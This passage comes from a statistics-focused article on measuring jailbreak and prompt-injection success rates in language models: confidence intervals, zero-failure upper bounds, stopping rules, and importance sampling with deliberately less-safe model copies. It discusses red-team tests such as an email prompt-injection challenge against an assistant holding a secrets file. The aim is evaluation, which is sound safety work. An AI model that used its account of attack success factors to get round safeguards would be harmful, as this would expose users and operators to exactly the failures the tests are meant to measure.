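Wilson's method still relies on the normal distribution, while the Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end, 1.2%, is the value of $p$ at which two or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, 31.7%, is the value at which two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever $p$ is. The guarantee makes the interval wider, because successes come in whole numbers and coverage can't be exactly 95% for every $p$.

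The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of $p$ is before the test, and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. After $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution (one of a family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters $c+\tfrac12$ and $n-c+\tfrac12$, as if the tester had seen an extra half success and half failure. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves an interval of 2.1% to 28.4%. Strictly, this is a credible interval, which means that, given the prior, $p$ has a 95% probability of lying inside it. We can still check its coverage the same way as for the others.

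| Method | Interval for 2 in 20 | Coverage over 20 runs if $p$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −3.1% to 23.1% | 87.6% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 30.1% | 95.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.2% to 31.7% | 98.9% |
| Jeffreys | 2.1% to 28.4% | 95.7% |

Nearly all the Wald interval's misses in this example come from tests with no successes, which happen 12% of the time.

Even the better methods give wide intervals when there are few runs. After 2 successes in 20, the prompt might work anywhere from one time in 40 to nearly one time in three. If the observed share stays at 10%, the Wilson interval narrows to 5.5% to 17.4% at 100 runs and 8.3% to 12.0% at 1,000. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many runs.

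### Which interval to use

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the coverage of the 95% Wald interval jumps up and down as $n$ and $p$ change, even when the sample is large and $p$ isn't too close to 0 or 1. This contradicts the usual advice that the interval is fine under those conditions. With 100 runs, coverage is 95.2% when $p$ is 10.6% and 91.1% when $p$ is 10.7%. When $p$ is 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 runs, then falls to 79.2% at 592.

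One extra run can do this because only a few outcomes are likely. At 591 runs, a tester who sees exactly one success gets an interval that ends just above the true rate of 0.5%. At 592 runs, the interval for one success ends just below 0.5%, so it misses the true rate for the roughly 15% of testers who get that result.

Textbooks give conditions meant to rule out such cases, for example that $np$ and $n(1-p)$ should both be at least 5. The tester can't check this condition without knowing $p$, and meeting it isn't enough. With 40 runs and a $p$ of 50%, both numbers are 20, but coverage is still only 91.9%.

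For 40 runs or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. For more than 40, they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval because it's simple and very similar to the other two. In its most common form, the tester adds two successes and two failures to the data and then uses the Wald formula.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached much the same conclusion for tests of language models. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation behind the Wald interval. They simulated 80,000 small tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known success rates. Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the data to see how much the estimate varies, also covered the true rate too rarely. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well at every test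 size. On a real tool-use test with 20 questions, some models' Wald intervals had zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%.

The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates uniformly from 0 to 1, which exactly matches the prior behind their Bayesian interval, so good average coverage is almost automatic. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the Wald interval. They also assume that every trial has the same success probability, which is doubtful for a list of different questions but suits re-runs of one prompt very well.

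Average coverage can hide poor coverage at very low success probabilities, which matter a lot for jailbreaks. With 20 runs, a single success gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.89%. If $p$ is slightly lower than that, the interval covers it only when there are no successes, which happens 84% of the time. Brown and colleagues found that this dip in coverage persists at any sample size, at a $p$ of about $0.18/n$, and that Jeffreys intervals have similar dips.

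Wald is unsuitable for counts this small. Wilson is a good default for describing how often a prompt works, since its formula is simple and common statistics software includes it. Clopper-Pearson is better when someone will rely on the 95% as a guarantee, for example in a claim that a prompt works less than some stated share of the time. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", but in a safety claim an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm than one that misses the true rate too often.

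### Stopping at the first success

All four intervals assume that the tester chose $n$ in advance. A tester may instead re-run a prompt until it works and then stop. This is enough to show that the prompt can work, but as we have seen, dividing one success by the $N$ runs it took overestimates $p$ on average.

To see why, suppose again that $p$ is 10%. The first run succeeds 10% of the time, and the estimate is then 100%. The first success comes on the second run 9% of the time, for an estimate of 50%, and on the third run 8.1% of the time, for an estimate of 33%. Averaging over all possible values of $N$ gives

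$$\sum_{N=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{N}\, p(1-p)^{N-1} = \frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

which is 25.6%, more than two and a half times the true value. Tests that succeed on the first run contribute 10 points on their own, which already equals the true rate, and all the others push the average higher. The exaggeration is worse for rarer successes: a $p$ of 1% gives an average estimate of 4.7%. Giving up after 20 runs and recording a zero barely helps, since it only lowers the 25.6% to 25.1%.

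The simplest remedy is to choose $n$ in advance and finish all the runs, whatever the results. But it's hard to choose a good $n$ without knowing $p$. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) points out that a count of 1,000 blood cells might put the frequency of one type at 20% ± 1.3%, which is more precise than most purposes need, or at 1% ± 0.31%, which is too imprecise to tell 1% from 2%.

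One solution is to fix the number of successes instead and keep going until they arrive, a design now known as inverse binomial sampling. In a second paper, *On a method of estimating frequencies*, Haldane (1945) proved that if the $m$-th success comes on run $N$, the unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{m-1}{N-1}$$

and not $m/N$. The formula needs an $m$ of at least 2. In effect it throws away the last run, which had to be a success because the test couldn't have ended otherwise. So if a tester planned 20 runs and saw two successes, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%. If the tester planned to stop at the second success and it came on run 20, the estimate is 1/19, or 5.3%, even if the 20 responses are identical. In the planned 20-run test, the last run could have failed.

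With this design, the relative error depends mainly on $m$. Ten successes give a typical error of about a third of the true value, whether that value is 20% or 1%. But reaching ten successes takes 100 runs on average when $p$ is 10% and 1,000 when it is 1%. If the prompt never works, the test never ends, so in practice the tester also needs a maximum number of runs.

Switching to a Bayesian interval doesn't solve the problem either. With a uniform prior, the interval depends only on the counts, but its coverage still depends on the rule the tester used to stop. If $p$ is 10% and the tester stops at the first success, the interval contains the true value only 90% of the time, mostly because it misses whenever the first run succeeds.

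### Intervals that allow checking along the way

Many testers check the results as they come in and stop when the interval seems narrow enough or supports a clear conclusion. An ordinary 95% interval is then no longer guaranteed to contain the true success rate 95% of the time, because each new run is another chance for it to miss. Someone who checks for long enough will eventually see an interval that excludes the true rate.

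A confidence sequence solves this. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value at once. The tester can then stop at any point and for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper about testing explanations of how models work internally, gives a simple recipe. It divides the permitted 5% error among all possible values of $n$, so that the portion for $n$ runs is $\delta_n = 6(0.05)/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these portions add up to 5%. The interval after $n$ runs is

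$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

A tester who may stop re-running the prompt at any point can get a valid 95% confidence interval by applying Hoeffding's inequality at every run count $n$ and splitting the 5% error across them in proportion to $1/n^2$. This interval is easy to calculate but very wide. It extends 50 percentage points either side of the observed success rate at 20 runs, 26 points at 100 and 9.5 points at 1,000. After 2 successes in 20 runs, it shows only that $p$, the prompt's true success rate, is below about 60%.

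Newer methods do better by framing the problem as gambling, as in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022). A gambler bets on each run at odds that would be fair if $p$ had some particular value, say 40%. If $p$ is 40%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. So if the money does grow twentyfold, we can reject 40%. The confidence sequence consists of the values not yet rejected. If the gambler splits the starting money evenly among all fixed betting strategies, 2 successes in 20 leave a range of 0.4% to 41%, and 10 in 100 leave 2.9% to 22.8%. The Wilson intervals are 2.8% to 30.1% and 5.5% to 17.4%, so the freedom to stop at any time still makes the ranges noticeably wider.

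An interval that holds for every $n$ can be worth its extra width when runs are expensive or when the tester only needs to know whether $p$ is above or below some limit. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies the idea to false statements. Its method samples responses to one input until it can certify that the failure rate is above or below the limit, and returns "undecided" if it runs out of samples first. It needs few samples when the failure rate is far above the limit and many when the rate is close to it. The same design would work for jailbreaks, but the paper's formula gives intervals slightly too narrow to hold for every $n$, so a tester should use one of the other formulas. For a routine test with 20 or 50 cheap runs per prompt, a fixed $n$ is simpler and gives narrower intervals.

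### Are three samples per prompt enough?

In an April 2026 study, Luo and Gowda tested how much the first few extra runs reveal. They took harmful and harmless requests from the public test set JailbreakBench and drew between one and five responses per prompt from four small models: DistilGPT2, two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a Gemma model. They measured ASR@k for $k$ from 1 to 5, judging responses with simple rules that looked for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like text.

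The measured success rate rose with the number of samples, mostly over the first few. Luo and Gowda conclude that about three samples per prompt reveal most of the vulnerability observable in practice, and that more samples mainly add cost.

The data contain too few successes to support a specific number. With three samples per prompt, there were 16 successes for DistilGPT2 and 4 for Gemma. Gemma's rate was about 2%, which implies roughly 200 cases and a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5%. One or two more successes would change the shape of its curve. Luo and Gowda plot bootstrap intervals, which Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable for small samples. DistilGPT2 is also an odd choice for a jailbreak study, because it is an old text-completion model that was never trained to refuse.

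A more basic problem is that the curve can flatten while many successes remain to be found. If $p$ is a prompt's chance of success on each run, the $k$-th run adds the average of $p(1-p)^{k-1}$ to the success rate, and this shrinks as $k$ grows for any set of prompts that sometimes work and sometimes fail. Suppose that 10 prompts in a set work half the time and 90 work 1% of the time. The expected number with at least one success is 5.9 after one run, 9.3 after two, 11.4 after three, 12.9 after four and 14.1 after five. The curve levels off because most of the 10 easy prompts have already succeeded. A tester who saw this could easily stop after three runs, although the expected number rises to 67 after 100 runs.

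## Putting an upper bound on rare harmful outputs

If a model refuses a prompt on every run, the observed success rate is 0%, but the true success probability $p$ may still be above zero. The tester can only work out how large $p$ could be before that many refusals in a row would be implausible.

### The bound after zero successes

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of $n$ failures in a row, $(1-p)^n$, drops to 5%:

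$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model refuses in all 300 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p$, its probability of producing a harmful output in a single run, is 0.99%. If $p were any higher, the chance of seeing 300 refusals would be less than 5%.

You can approximate the bound without a calculator. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the equation becomes $np = -\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. Rounding up to 3 gives an upper bound of $3/n$, known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about an operation with no complications. They state the rule for more than 30 patients. At 30, it gives 10%, while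 the exact bound is 9.5%. For smaller samples, Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests $3/(n+1.7)$, which stays within about 1% of the exact value for three or more runs.

| Runs, all refused | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Harmful outputs per million attempts at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 29,500 |
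| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The last column gives the average number of harmful outputs that the test has not ruled out. It isn't a forecast, because the true rate could be far below the bound. Even 3,000 refusals in a row are consistent with a rate of about 0.1%, or about 1,000 harmful outputs in a million such attempts.

To find how many runs a given claim needs, solve the same equation for $n$:

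$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Ruling out a success probability of 10% or higher with 95% confidence takes 29 runs with no harmful output. Ruling out 1% takes 299 such runs, 0.1% takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about three million.

Passing such a test reliably requires a true rate well below the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the prompt really works 0.01% of the time. It still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,995 runs. If it succeeds once, the tester needs a bound that allows for one success, about $4.7/n$, which requires about 4,700 runs in total instead of 2,995. The tester should plan for this in advance, because adding runs only after a disappointing result weakens the 95% guarantee.

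### How far the prior drives the answer

Unlike an upper bound, a Bayesian analysis gives the most plausible rate, but the result depends heavily on the prior when no jailbreak attempts have succeeded.

A Beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$, such as the Jeffreys prior, acts roughly like $a$ earlier successes and $b$ earlier failures. After $n$ clean runs, the average estimate is therefore $a/(a+b+n)$. Here are the results of 300 clean runs under four priors.

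| Prior | Average estimate | 95% upper bound | Expected harmful outputs per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.33% | 0.99% | 3,300 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.17% | 0.64% | 1,700 |
| Similar models failed 5% of the time, Beta(5, 95) | 1.25% | 2.3% | 12,500 |
| Failures are about one in 10,000, Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.0097% | 0.029% | 97 |

The average estimates from the same data differ by a factor of almost 130. With the most optimistic prior, the test hardly changed the upper bound, which was already 0.030% before the first run. Even the uniform and Jeffreys priors, both meant to express ignorance, give estimates that differ by a factor of two. A third prior of this kind, proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$, doesn't give a usable answer, because it puts so much weight near zero that the updated distribution has no finite total.

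*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes this as a reason to use real prior knowledge. It argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when used in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds, and that comparisons between bounds can be incoherent.

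Averaging upper bounds or ranking models by them can mislead. Suppose a model refuses all 300 prompts in each of ten jailbreak categories. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for each category, so the average is also 1%, but pooling all 3,000 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.1% for the overall rate. Now suppose model A has no failures in 100 attempts and model B has five in 1,000. A's upper bound is 3% and B's is about 1%, so ranking the models by upper bound would favour B only because it had more tests.

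Informative priors are easiest to justify for a company's internal decisions about where to spend its safety budget. They are harder to justify in published results, because a developer who chooses an optimistic enough prior can report a tiny failure rate after hardly any testing, and readers may have good reasons not to share that prior. New jailbreaks also tend to work because they differ from old ones, so a prior based on past attacks may not apply to them. A developer should therefore always publish the number of attempts and the plain bound, even if it adds a Bayesian estimate.

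### A perfect score on 300 election prompts

AI companies publish a system card, a report on abilities and safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It includes a test with 300 harmful prompts about elections. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.67% (±0.66%) of the time. The other eight scores for harmful prompts in the table, which cover this model on Claude.ai and four earlier models, are all 100%, with no interval.

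A score of 99.67% is one failure in 300. The Wald formula gives ±0.65%, and two standard small-sample corrections (dividing by 299 instead of 300, and using Student's t distribution) raise it to the published ±0.66%. The same calculation reproduces the ±0.93% that Anthropic gives elsewhere in the table for two refusals in 300 harmless prompts.

The range is 99.01% to 100.33%, which includes impossible rates above 100%. For one failure in 300, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0.06% to 1.9%, so the Wald interval's upper limit of 0.99% is about half what it should be. With no failures, the Wald interval has zero width, which may be why the perfect scores have no interval. Even 300 harmless responses out of 300 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.99%, but a reader could easily conclude that 100% is certain and 99.67% is not.

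The scores also give no reason to think that Mythos 5.1 is worse than the others. If two models have the same failure rate and are tested the same number of times, a single failure between them is equally likely to come from either model.

The number of responses may not always be 300. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 refused 0.17% (±0.33%) of the harmless prompts, which is one in 600. Perhaps it answered each prompt twice, with and without extended reasoning, as Opus models did in another test in the same system card. If it also answered each harmful prompt twice, its 100% score puts an upper bound of 0.5% on its rate of harmful responses.

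Some of the 300 prompts are surely more dangerous than others, but the bound still holds for their average success probability. If each prompt worked 1% of the time, the chance of a clean test would be 4.9%. If three always worked and the rest never did, the average would also be 1%, but a clean test would be impossible. For a given average, variation between prompts can only make a clean test less likely, so a bound that assumes no variation is conservative.

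However, the test puts almost no bound on any individual prompt's success rate. A prompt that works 90% of the time has a 10% chance of failing on its only run, and if the other 299 prompts never worked, the average success rate would be just 0.3%.

The bound also covers only single-message requests. In a separate Anthropic election test with multi-turn conversations, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 90% (±5%) of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests used different scenarios and standards, but the near-perfect score on single messages was not enough to predict the multi-turn result.

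### What 6,000 failed emails show

In a June blog post, Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed a public challenge to hack an AI assistant by email. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to a file of secrets that participants tried to make it reveal. Such attacks, like the hidden instructions in CAISI's test, are called prompt injection. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

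The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05%. But Willison warns that the result "provides no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He is right, and more attempts of the same kind would not change that.

The bound applies to the average success probability of the attempts people made. If an attack always worked but only one attempt in 2,000 used it, 6,000 attempts would include three uses on average, with a 5% chance of none. The test therefore can't rule out an attack that always works but that very few participants would think of, and a skilled attacker doesn't choose attacks at random from those that website visitors submit.

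Even for ordinary attempts, 0.05% is too optimistic. Fernando Irarrázaval, who ran the challenge, reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) that it received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in its first three days. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If such near-copies mostly succeed or fail together, the number of independent attempts may be closer to the number of senders. With 2,000 independent attempts, the bound is 0.15%.

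The assistant also remembered earlier emails. Around email 500 it noted that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise, and after a few hundred attacks it began skipping emails that looked like more of the same. Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Later attackers therefore faced an assistant that was already suspicious, while in normal use a single malicious email would arrive among harmless ones. Most attempts were also single messages. Irarrázaval considers someone who builds trust over 20 exchanges more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once.

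The test still shows that simple attacks rarely work on this assistant, at least while it is under obvious attack. But more emails of the same kind would add little. The 6,000 attempts cost $500 in model use, or about 8 cents each. At that price, lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million attempts and $250,000, and the result would still apply only to the same sort of attacker.

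### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Importance sampling, the main method for estimating tiny probabilities without millions of runs, makes the rare event common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a model gives harmful help once in 10,000 responses, always with the same text, and an altered copy of the model produces that text half the time. In 100 responses from the copy, about 50 are harmful. Each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, so each counts as 1/5,000 of a success. The estimate is 50/5,000 successes in 100 responses, or one in 10,000.

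In general, if $P(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the original model, $Q(y)$ is its probability under the copy, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where the responses $y_i$ come from the copy. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful response that the original can. But a single estimate can be badly wrong. Say the original model reaches harmful help equally often by two routes, and the copy almost always takes the first. Most estimates will then be half the true value. Once in a while the copy takes the second route, and that one response gets such a large weight that the estimate is far too high.

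Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on a simplified problem. They used greedy decoding, so the only randomness came from the input, which they built from random tokens of a certain type, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was the model's next token being a particular word or symbol. Their two methods changed the distribution of inputs. One raised the probability of input tokens that increased the target's score. The other used a random walk through possible inputs, in which a search adapted from the GCG attack replaced one token at a time.

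Another method, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of an event without finding any input that triggers it. It uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing its output. The better of its two versions records the activations for 65,536 random inputs just before the model computes its final scores, and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, making about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and calculates how many would give the target token the highest score. The simpler version assumes that the gap between the target's score and the top score follows a bell curve.

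To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran three very small models, with one, two and four layers, each on 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types. They chose target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find anything. The table converts the squared errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into a typical factor by which an estimate was off.

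| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, search | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, though its typical error, a factor of five, is still large. The figures also overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would know in practice. They did this partly because many estimates were exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to this adjustment for the same reason in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and propose a score that can handle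 estimates of zero. They also find that recombining activations tends to overestimate rare events, because the two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event can be the last of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them with small random changes, and repeats. When over- and underestimates count equally, it beats recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties on the two-layer one. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, recombination can be the better choice because it tends to overestimate.

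Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because searching for an input that causes a given output can be hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They acknowledge that their experiments are far from realistic misuse. A harmful answer is hundreds of tokens long, and people don't write prompts by drawing each word independently.

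### Rare harmful answers to a fixed prompt

More recent work studies the success probability of a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) sent 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording to five open models. They compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 responses at temperature 1, and counted the requests with at least one response that a judge model labeled harmful.

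| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the rare successes may be judge errors, and this problem grows as real successes become rarer. Still, the table shows that one refusal is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a request that someone might send thousands of times.

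To avoid drawing 10,000 responses for every prompt, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a less safe copy of the model. They make the copy by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. If this change is too strong, the copy's responses differ so much from the original's that the importance weights become unstable. To prevent this, they can mix the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or let the copy write only the opening and the original write the rest. They choose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

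The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 responses are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary responses would contain no success 95% of the time. The comparison is less reliable at this level because the reference values are rough too. Even 10,000 ordinary responses would contain no success 37% of the time.

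Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied much lower probabilities by choosing events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as whether certain tokens appear in the output. They train the weights of a copy of the model to make the event more likely, rather than steering its activations. A second term in the training objective penalises the copy for differing too much from the original, and the penalty gets stronger when a few responses start to dominate the estimate. The method can start without examples of the rare event, but it needs a score that rises smoothly as the model gets closer to producing one.

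For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, with training included. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates made from 128 responses were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability, on average across events rarer than one in ten million. That is imprecise, but ordinary sampling would almost certainly have found none of these events in 128 responses. Yang and colleagues also tested the approach from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which explores possible outputs through a series of small changes. That approach never found the events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

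These methods need access to the model's internals, or at least to the exact probability of every token. Developers have this access, but outside testers of commercial models usually don't. No one has yet shown that the methods can estimate one-in-a-billion probabilities as accurately for harmful advice, which a model can phrase in many ways, as they can for the presence of certain tokens.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

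A precise estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to deceive the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Among a million users, some will happen on wordings that are unusually likely to produce one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how effective the best of those wordings will be. They estimate the success probability of each prompt in a small test set and use only the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that the top values of many distributions follow a regular pattern. Jones and colleagues assume that $-\ln(-\ln Q(n))$ rises in a straight line with $\ln n$, where $Q(n)$ is the success probability that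 only one prompt in $n$ reaches. They fit the line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger $n$.

As a simplified example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the best one succeeds 1% of the time and the tenth best 0.1%. One prompt in 100 therefore reaches $10^{-3}$, and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-2}$. Using ten times as many prompts reduces the size of the exponent from 3 to 2, dividing it by 1.5. If we extend a straight line through these two points, each further factor of ten divides it by 1.5 again. The best of 10,000 prompts should succeed with probability $10^{-1.33}$, or 4.6%, and the best of 100,000 with probability $10^{-0.89}$, or 13%.

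Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest success probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. In most tests, they defined success as the tested model producing one particular harmful sentence, because that sentence's probability can be calculated without sampling.

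The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a line to only ten points makes the result sensitive to which prompts are in the test set.

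A smaller test came closer to real jailbreak testing. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted a success whenever a keyword from the instructions appeared. The method's average error in predicting the highest success probability was 17 percentage points, and it correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. But a keyword is a crude sign of useful instructions, and this version takes at least a million responses. Angell and colleagues need fewer responses because they estimate each prompt's probability with importance sampling before fitting the tail. They report that this gives accurate predictions for new prompts.

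All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt to the model's responses. They also never forecast to more than about a thousand times the size of the test set, so the straight-line trend could fail at the scale of a real product.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much the choice of prompts can matter. Their method also uses multilevel splitting but needs only the model's responses, so it works on commercial models. They measured how often artificially generated prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive output. Splitting needs intermediate steps, which length and repetition provide but a judge that only distinguishes refusal from compliance does not. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated that Claude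 Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort has a 0.03% chance of producing a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with that many prompts would have found about one such response.

Eshra and colleagues generate the prompts using a second model's vocabulary. When they switched to a different second model, the estimates for the same target rose or fell by up to a factor of 100. They therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

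## Dividing a budget between prompts and re-runs, and comparing two models

A tester with a budget of 600 attempts could send 600 prompts once each or 60 prompts ten times each. The first option gives a more precise estimate of the average success rate, often by a wide margin. Only the second shows how much the success rate varies between prompts.

### Two sources of error in an average

An average success rate can be wrong because the tester happened to choose prompts that work unusually well or badly. It can also be wrong because those prompts succeeded more or less often than their success probabilities would suggest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two errors using variance, the square of the standard deviation. For $N$ prompts run $n$ times each, the variance of the average is

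$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success probability across prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single run within a prompt. The square root of the expression is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors give the 95% margin of error. More re-runs per prompt shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both.

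The two variances always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average success probability. The share that comes from differences between prompts, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/[\mu(1-\mu)]$, is called the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if all prompts have the same success probability and 1 if every prompt either always works or never does. For a fixed total of $T = Nn$ attempts, the formula becomes

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{T}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

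The part in square brackets, the design effect, is smallest when $n$ is 1. A second run of the same prompt partly repeats the information from the first, and if the prompt always works, the second run adds nothing new. The table shows the margins for 600 attempts with an average success rate of 10%.

| Design | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts, 1 run each | ±2.4 points | ±2.4 points | ±2.4 points |
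| 120 prompts, 5 runs each | ±2.4 | ±4.2 | ±5.4 |
| 60 prompts, 10 runs each | ±2.4 | ±5.6 | ±7.6 |
| 20 prompts, 30 runs each | ±2.4 | ±9.5 | ±13.1 |

Some errors don't shrink with more prompts or more re-runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the choice of temperature, model and scoring method as sources of such errors. To find out how much these choices matter, a tester has to repeat the test with different ones.

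### When re-runs are worth the money

One run per prompt can't show how much prompts differ, and ASR@k depends on that. The three sets of prompts described earlier all had an average success probability of 5%, so running 1,000 prompts from any of them once produces about 50 successes. With two runs per prompt, the expected share that succeeds both times is the average of $p^2$, which equals $\mu^2+\sigma_b^2$. That is 2 or 3 prompts in 1,000 if every prompt works 5% of the time, 5 if half of them work 10% of the time, and 50 if one in twenty always works.

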